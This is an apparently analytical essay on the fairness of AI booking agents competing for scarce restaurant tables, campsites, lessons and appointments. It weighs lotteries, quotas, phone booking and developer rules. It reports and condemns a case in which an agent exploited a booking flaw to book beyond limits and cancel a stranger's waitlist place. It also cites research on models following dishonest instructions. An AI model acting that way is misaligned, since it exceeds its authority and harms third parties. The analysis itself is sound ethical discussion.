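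Suppose 100 patients phone a surgery that can answer one call a minute. If it answers calls in order, many patients ring at the start and wait on hold. The last patient to ring gets through straight away, but late in the morning. If she were better off than the patients who rang earlier, some of them would ring later too. So unless everyone rings at the start, time on hold cancels out the benefit of being served sooner, and all the patients end up only as well off as she is. If the surgery answers the newest call first, ringing early is less of an advantage, so patients spread out their calls and spend less time on hold.

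An agent that waits on hold without taking up its user's time would also remove that waste. The order of service would then matter only because it decides who goes first. But a patient who had been on hold for an hour would probably be furious to hear that the surgery was answering newer calls first.

Their result doesn't apply to the restaurant, because 380 of the 400 people never get a table. Reversing the order wouldn't stop agents either. If the restaurant gave its tables to the last 20 people to apply before a deadline, agents would send their requests a fraction of a second before it, as bidding software already does in online auctions.

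### Favouring some applicants

Wind would go further than an equal draw. He suggested to Isaacs that operators could give extra weight to people who have missed out before, people with accessibility needs and, where appropriate, people who live nearby. They could also set aside some places for local residents. He worries that agents will help wealthier people from anywhere in the world find cheap campsites and classes, while residents put up with the crowds and the environmental damage.

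Suppose half of the 400 diners missed out last time and get two tickets each, while the other half get one. Each diner in the first group then has about a 6.6% chance of a table, and each in the second has about 3.4%. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, including anyone who has just moved to the area. Agents could also abuse the rule by entering their users in draws for tables they don't want, because each loss would earn extra tickets. An operator could reduce this abuse by capping the extra tickets, but that would also limit the help for people who have genuinely been unlucky.

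Setting places aside for residents can greatly reduce everyone else's chances. If the restaurant fills ten of its 20 tables by drawing from 100 local applicants and the other ten by drawing from everyone not yet chosen, locals have about a 12% chance and visitors 2.6%. For the visitors, that is as bad as competing against ten agents. A parks agency could defend favoring residents more easily than a restaurant, because residents may have paid for the park through their taxes and have to live with the traffic. Even so, residents without proof of address could miss out, and a person with a disability might have to share medical details to get extra weight in the draw.

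### Going back to the telephone

Some British restaurateurs would rather take bookings by phone than redesign their online systems. On 28 November 2026, four days after Meta launched Muse in Britain, The Guardian reported that restaurants were receiving automated enquiries online and by phone, and that some were reconsidering their use of digital booking. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) adds that nobody has published industry figures on the scale of the disruption. The evidence for a return to the phone therefore comes mostly from a few owners' statements.

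Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine, who would like to drop online booking, gets many emails offering to hand his bookings and phone calls over to AI. According to Infostart, these emails make him keener to keep doing the work himself. Jeremy King of Simpson's in the Strand likes new technology but says restaurants must learn to manage without it if it works against them.

When a restaurant takes bookings by phone, everyone has to book at the pace of a conversation. If each call takes three minutes, one person can take 20 bookings in an hour, and an agent's half-second lead in choosing a table no longer matters. But phone booking is still first-come-first-served, so an agent still has an advantage because it can redial without a pause and wait on hold all morning.

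More importantly, the person who answers the phone can ask questions and refuse a booking. That protects other callers only if they can recognise an agent. Strauss recognised one by its voice, but someone who speaks through a communication device could arouse the same suspicion. Phone booking is also harder for deaf people, people who don't speak the language well and people calling from distant time zones. Regulars and people with contacts are likely to do better. If restaurants took every booking by phone, Kimberley Coke, who relies on such contacts to book for celebrities, would have less to fear from AI enquiries. She told The Guardian that a flood of them would be frightening and could cause total chaos.

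### People without agents

Operators may not redesign anything, and some people will keep booking by hand. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with inequality between people whose agents differ in quality. They cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect this advantage to grow because agents can negotiate far more often than people can, and they compare this with high-frequency trading. They warn that the digital divide could keep widening without rules to prevent it.

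In one of their scenarios, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way and receives payment in a currency that agents use among themselves, which it can spend on something else its user wants. A person without an agent would presumably be left out, and could lose the room and get nothing in return.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied people without assistants more directly, in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played the customers, their assistants and six rental companies, which charged a daily rate and extra fees. Half of the 200 customers got an assistant. A tenth never did, and Huang and Xiao tracked what that group paid.

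Huang and Xiao expected customers without assistants to lose money, because companies might raise the daily rate for everyone if assistants helped their users avoid fees. A simpler model predicted that this would cost each unassisted customer $3.60 a day. Across 30 simulated markets, the loss averaged $0.40 a day, with a plausible range from a saving of $0.60 to a loss of $1.30, so they found no clear harm. Customers with assistants saved $8.70 a day after the companies had adjusted their prices. The companies also cut their fees, which helped customers without assistants too.

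The result is reassuring about car rental but offers little evidence about scarce restaurant tables. The companies in the simulation could change their prices, and customers who ended the day without a car did so mainly because they had never finished booking one. A restaurant with 20 tables and no reservation fee has no fee to cut, and when an agent takes the last table, another diner goes without.

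## Whether the user, the agent or its developer should hold back, and when

In April 2026 Andrew Bird of Melbourne used OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model act for its user, to try to book gym classes that filled up fast. He ran it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing this, the agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. ABC News in Australia reported this on 10 August, and dozens of outlets retold the story with differing details.

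### What the gym agent did

Bird first asked the agent to book popular classes. The gym let members book only a limited time ahead, but the software behind its website didn't enforce the limit. The agent reported that it had booked him into classes months beyond the limit.

Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes ABC's report of the agent's reply, which said that the system never checked who was cancelling a reservation and that the agent had tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it added. Bird told it to undo the cancellation, but the system did check who was joining a list, so the agent couldn't put the stranger back, and the stranger could only rejoin at the end. Bird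 then had the agent draft an email telling the software's supplier about the flaw, and approved it, but nobody seems to have told the stranger.

The agent's message contradicts IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, which reports that Bird took first place, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, which reports that the agent removed someone from the class itself. It is less clear whether the cancellation came before or after Bird's question. The Next Web puts it before, as an unprompted test, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* put it after. The word "already" fits either order. Bird did not ask the agent to remove anyone in either version. If the cancellation came first, he had asked only for classes,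 and if it came second, the agent treated his question as an instruction.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Bird, whose company sells AI products, and Information Age reports that this made many readers sceptical. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC story, says that he declined an interview and had deleted his blog post. In that post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had done so. The messages make the story credible, though the supplier told ABC that it doesn't discuss security matters.

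Both critics and defenders of booking agents can condemn what this one did. Critics will point out that people on a numbered waiting list hold places, so this was plainly queue-jumping. Defenders argue only that everyone is free to ask for a place nobody holds yet, which doesn't justify taking one that a stranger already has. Booking months beyond the limit is no better, since it is more like entering Oklahoma before the settlers' starting signal than riding a fast horse after it.

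They may still disagree about who should have prevented it.

### The user chose the goal

The user is the obvious person to blame, because he sent the software to get the place and would have benefited. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Next Web, argued that Bird had asked to go to the top of the list when the gym had no legitimate way to put him there.

The objection is that a user often doesn't know how the agent will get what he wants, as with the investor who used Instinct. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* treats Bird's request for a class as an ordinary errand that the agent took much too far. The Next Web repeats Engadget's question about whether he should have had to specify "no hacking" when he asked for a class. If a user had to foresee and forbid every bad shortcut, he might as well do the booking himself.

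That is a good defence of a user's first request, but a weaker one after he has had a warning. When the agent reported that it had booked classes months ahead, Bird had reason to think it wasn't respecting the gym's limits. A careful person would have told it to stop and cancel those bookings before giving it anything else to do.

A user can also avoid learning too much. Köbis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 *Nature* paper on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more if the number reported was higher. Some reported it themselves. Others had a machine report for them, which they instructed by writing rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

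About 95% of people were honest when they reported the number themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules, which meant spelling out any lie, and only 12% to 16% were honest when they used the dial. In further experiments, participants instructed language models or other people in ordinary words. According to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the models were substantially more likely than the human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it, and a specific ban on cheating in the task worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

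A booking instruction is usually more like the dial than the written rules. "Get me a table on any Friday" sets a goal and leaves the means open, so a user who would never type in a false name might be content not to ask how his agent got the table. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites studies that link the die task to behaviour outside the laboratory: people who lied about die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport or miss work without a reason.

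But the experiments are about lying, and booking fast under one's own name involves no lie. Everyone who rolled a three knew that the honest report was three, whereas people at a noon release disagree about whether speed is unfair. A dishonest report also didn't take a scarce place from another participant. The study therefore gives good reason to expect more false names and evaded limits when people give an agent a goal, but little evidence on whether someone who sends a fast agent is behaving badly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will most likely grow as people delegate more, because models tend to comply with their users. That prediction may be wrong if newer models refuse more often. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually reject requests like the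 one in the gym case.

### The agent should refuse some means

Steinberger's remark suggests building the limit into the agent. When the agent books, its user is at work or asleep, and only the agent can tell that the next step would cancel someone else's reservation. On this view, the agent should refuse to take that step, even if the user wants it to.

An agent can't be responsible the way a person can, because nobody can fine it or make it apologise sincerely to the stranger. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the Australian lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC. So a demand that the agent refuse is a demand on whoever builds or configures it. Graham Barlow of TechRadar, also quoted in The Next Web, now ends every instruction to an agent by telling it to use only the options an ordinary user has and to ask before doing anything irreversible. That instruction would have stopped the gym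 agent twice, but it wouldn't have slowed Instinct down, because an ordinary user may reload a page.

Tactics such as cancelling a stranger's booking are easy to rule out because they are wrong in almost every setting, but booking quickly is harder to rule out. An agent that held back whenever it might displace somebody would be useless for booking scarce places, and it has no good way to judge who else wants them. It might only be giving way to another user's agent or a reseller's.

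It would be worse still if the agent held back without telling its user. Suppose it waits two minutes after a noon release out of consideration for people booking by hand. When Barmann tried to book at Julius' Castle, a month of tables went in about 90 seconds, so at that speed the user would get nothing. She would be worse off than if she had no agent, because she relied on it and gave up the 5% chance she had of booking by hand. She also couldn't correct the problem, because she wouldn't know about it. A human assistant who did this to an employer would deserve to be dismissed, even if the motive was kind.

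### The developer sets the pace

A developer's settings apply to everyone who uses its software, while each user considers only their own booking. One diner's agent checking every 18 seconds matters little, but if 500 patients used the same agent to watch a clinic's booking page, it would send 100,000 requests an hour, or about 28 a second. No individual patient would have chosen that, and the developer could prevent it with a single default setting.

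The developer knows how many of its own users want a table, but not how many people are booking by hand or using a rival's agent. The operator sees every request, although it can't always tell which come from software. A developer that slowed its agents out of fairness might therefore lose both the tables and its customers to a faster competitor. A user who holds back alone faces the same difficulty.

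In the gym case, it is also unclear who the developer was. Steinberger created OpenClaw, Anthropic trained the model that Bird ran in it, and a third company wrote the booking software with the missing check. Anthropic could train its model to refuse to cancel strangers' bookings. It had less control over how OpenClaw used the model, and because OpenClaw is open-source, anyone can alter it. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), accordingly told individuals to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users may be affected, and told organisations that write online services to scan their software for flaws.

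None of these three views works alone. It seems most sensible to give each party the decisions it can make. The user can decide whether to send an agent at all and can read the restaurant's policy. The developer can make the agent refuse to use false names or other people's accounts, and choose how often it checks for free tables.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two developers whose models run many of these agents have published rules for them. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, distinguish the people Claude acts for from everyone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but needn't represent that party's interests. It shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off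 weaker work as its best, which rules out secretly slowing down.

The gym agent fell well short of these standards. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour won't always match the document.

The document doesn't settle whether beating someone booking by hand to a table counts as harming a third party. The negotiation example favours defenders of booking agents, because it lets Claude try to get a good result for one side at the other's expense. But Askell and Carlsmith include fairness among the values Claude should weigh, and suggest imagining everyone who might send the same request and choosing the best policy for all of them. For a noon release, that is close to asking what would happen if everyone sent an agent. The answer could support a modest pace, but it could equally support going ahead, since 400 agents would leave every diner with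 the same 5% chance as before.

OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the people affected and following relevant social norms. When an agent takes the last table, someone else will foreseeably miss out. But if the people trying to book when tables are released share no custom about using software, the agent has no norm to follow.

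In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the principle of controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that a user can. In his reading, a model that thinks its user is making a mistake should warn the user and then leave the decision to them. It also shouldn't get round a prohibition indirectly or by passing the job to another agent. A model following these rules could tell a diner that the restaurant bans bots, or that its speed will probably deprive somebody else of a table. A ban might be a reason to stop, but without one the diner could tell the model to carry on.

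"Side effects" may also not be the right idea here. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says a model doing an errand should fill in details for itself while carefully controlling what else it changes in the world. Cancelling a stranger's place to get a gym class is a side effect in this sense. But when a diner books the last table, someone else's loss is part of the booking itself, so taking care cannot prevent it.

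Both documents condemn what happened at the gym. Neither gives a rule for lawful competition over a scarce place, though both lean towards letting the user compete. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, so even a clear rule would only partly show how its agents behave.

### Refusing, slowing down, asking and disclosing

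Some people who want agents to hold back may mean that an agent should refuse to book, which leaves its user to book by hand or find other software. Refusal makes sense for acts that are wrong at any speed, such as inventing a second diner to get round a limit. It goes too far when the only complaint is that the agent is fast, because a bus driver who is working when bookings open at noon would then have no chance of getting a table.

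A user whose agent slows down still has a chance of getting a booking. When bookings open, the agent could send its request after a random delay drawn from the times people usually take. If its user then lands at a random point in the order, she has about a 5% chance, like everyone else. For cancellations, the agent could check every ten minutes instead of every 18 seconds. The developer should tell users about the delay before they rely on the agent, and ideally let them choose between a slow agent and none.

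Asking the user works when a decision depends on something only he knows or can decide, such as whether he really needs two tables on the same night, would accept a later sitting, or is willing to go ahead when the restaurant's policy is unclear. The agent has to ask before the tables are released, because otherwise they will probably be gone by the time he answers. Asking also makes it harder for the user to avoid knowing what his agent will do. If Köbis and colleagues are right that vague goals make it easier for people to let a machine cheat for them, a question such as "Shall I enter a false name?" should stop many users who would otherwise have left the matter open.

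An agent can also tell the operator that it is software, so that a restaurant that objects can refuse it and one that doesn't object need not guess. But honest agents then get blocked while disguised ones get the tables. Disclosure is therefore a lot to ask when the operator automatically blocks all software and offers no authorised channel, though it is hard to see what entitles an agent to hide from an operator that has asked.

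An agent could combine these responses by identifying itself to a campsite's booking system, checking availability at a moderate pace and asking its user before booking a second weekend.

### Fifty users and one table

Suppose fifty people have asked one company's agents to book them a table at the same restaurant at eight o'clock this Friday, and only one table comes free. The company can't be equally loyal to all of them, since forty-nine will be disappointed whatever it does. A letting agent has the same problem when fifty clients want the same flat.

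If the company does nothing, its fifty agents compete with each other. At 200 requests an hour each, they send 10,000 an hour in total. If they check at unrelated times, one of them will find the table about a third of a second after it appears, on average. The fifty users are in effect in a lottery that nobody has told them about, and the restaurant has to handle all the requests.

The company could instead check once for all fifty. That would cut the traffic to 200 requests an hour and raise the average time before it finds the table to nine seconds, which would give someone booking by hand some chance. But the company would then have to choose which of the fifty gets the table, and there are several rules it could use.

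If several users want the same table, the company could give it to whoever gave the instruction first. This rewards people who plan ahead and is easy to explain, but it would soon encourage users to leave standing orders at every good restaurant in town. The company could instead favour subscribers on the most expensive plan, which would probably make the most money. It would then be selling priority for a table that the restaurant gives away free, and Sandel's complaint about paid queue-jumping would apply directly. It could also try to judge who needs the table most, but it can't check what users tell it, and some may repeatedly claim special occasions that aren't real.

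If fifty users want the same table, a draw gives each a 2% chance and is the easiest rule to defend to the losers. The company would have to announce the draw in advance and tell each user roughly how many others want the table, so that they can try another restaurant if they prefer. It would be misleading to advertise that the agent will "get you in" while it privately picks one winner from fifty.

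A fair draw among the company's own users does nothing for people outside it. Suppose 400 people want one of 20 tables, and these fifty have agents while the other 350 book by hand. Reliable agents would take every table, giving each user a 40% chance and the people booking by hand none. To leave everyone with a 5% chance, the company would have to take only two or three tables, in proportion to its share of the people who want one. It doesn't know that share, and a second company could take the tables it left, so it can't make the whole release fair by itself. The restaurant could do so by holding a single draw for all 400. The company should therefore choose fairly among its own users, and it can reasonably support a draw by the restaurant.

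### When restraint is due

Critics and reasonable defenders of fast booking agents should both accept that an agent shouldn't deceive anyone, take more than its user will use, or send so many requests that other people can't load the page. Each of these does harm that a single honest booking doesn't. Deceit is the clearest case for refusal. It is better for the developer to limit requests, because one user rarely overloads a site and can't tell when a thousand users together will.

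A known ban is nearly as strong a reason to hold back, especially if it protects other customers and some of them are complying with it. The reason is weaker when a disabled person can't use the operator's site by hand. She should still ask for an exception before sending an agent, but if the operator gives her no other way to book, it has a weak claim to her obedience.

When the good is a necessity, people have stronger reasons both to use an agent and to hold back. A patient in pain has more reason to use every honest means of getting an appointment than a diner has of getting a table, but the patient she displaces also has more to lose. Speed is therefore a bad way to decide who gets the appointment. Need counts strongly in favour of a system that sorts people by need, and against an agent that defeats one. Where no such system exists, need is a reason to keep the agent's advantage small,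 but hardly any reason for a patient to give up the agent altogether.

Whether an agent should hold back also depends on whether people who book by hand have another way to get a table. If a restaurant keeps half its tables for people who phone or walk in, agents can take every table offered online without shutting anyone out. If the website is the only way to book, agents can shut out everyone who books by hand, and only the operator can open another route.

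The table shows how these conditions bear on four kinds of place. Bans are missing because they vary from one operator to the next.

| | Restaurant table | Campsite | Children's swimming lessons | Medical appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a necessity? | No | No | Partly, because being able to swim protects a child | Often |
| Taking too much | Tables at three restaurants for one evening | A full week for a weekend's stay | Three classes for one child | Appointments at several clinics |
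| Likely deceit | False names | A friend's name to get round a limit on nights | A wrong age or level | Exaggerated symptoms |
| Another route for hand users | Phone, walking in, or another restaurant | Other parks, or sites kept for people who turn up | Perhaps none until next term | Phone or urgent care, if the clinic offers them |

At a restaurant that has no policy on agents, a defender would let a diner send one at full speed to book a single table in her own name. A critic would ask her to use a slower one because other people are holding back or have no agent. The critic's case is weak here, because the people who miss out lose a dinner and can eat elsewhere. At a restaurant that uses Resy, the critic's case is much stronger, and a defender who takes the fair-play argument seriously should agree that the diner should leave Instinct off.

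The two sides disagree more about campsites in a public park, because residents plausibly have equal claims to them. The critic would blame a camper who sends a fast agent, while the defender would blame the park for its system. Both have a point, and a slow agent would mostly satisfy both. Booking extra nights is easier to judge. Someone who books Monday to Sunday to camp on Saturday keeps other people out of an empty site, so an agent should ask its user about such a booking before making it, and should cancel nights the user no longer wants.

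A child who misses out on swimming lessons had no say in how the parents booked. Suppose 12 parents each have an agent reserve three classes for one child while they decide which time suits them. The 24 spare places may come back only after other families have given up. Defenders and critics of fast agents would both condemn that, but they would disagree about a father on a night shift who uses an agent to get his daughter one place. Defenders would say that parents may favour their own children, as they do when they set an alarm for the release. Critics would answer that his daughter's place makes another child miss a term of lessons, and that at a small pool with one beginners' class the others have nowhere else to go. A slow agent seems right for him, because it gives his daughter about the chance she would have had if he had been free to book by hand, and he can hardly claim more than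 that for her.

For a medical appointment, much depends on how the clinic decides who is seen first. If it keeps a list ordered by need or by date, an agent that moves its user up the list does what the gym agent did, and both sides would want it to refuse. They would also want it to refuse to describe a mild rash as severe to get an urgent slot. If the clinic gives the morning's appointments to whoever calls first, a defender would welcome an agent waiting on hold for someone too ill to do it, and a critic would have trouble objecting unless the agent redialled so fast that other callers couldn't get through. Both could also agree that an agent should book as quickly as it can when a late cancellation would otherwise leave an appointment empty.
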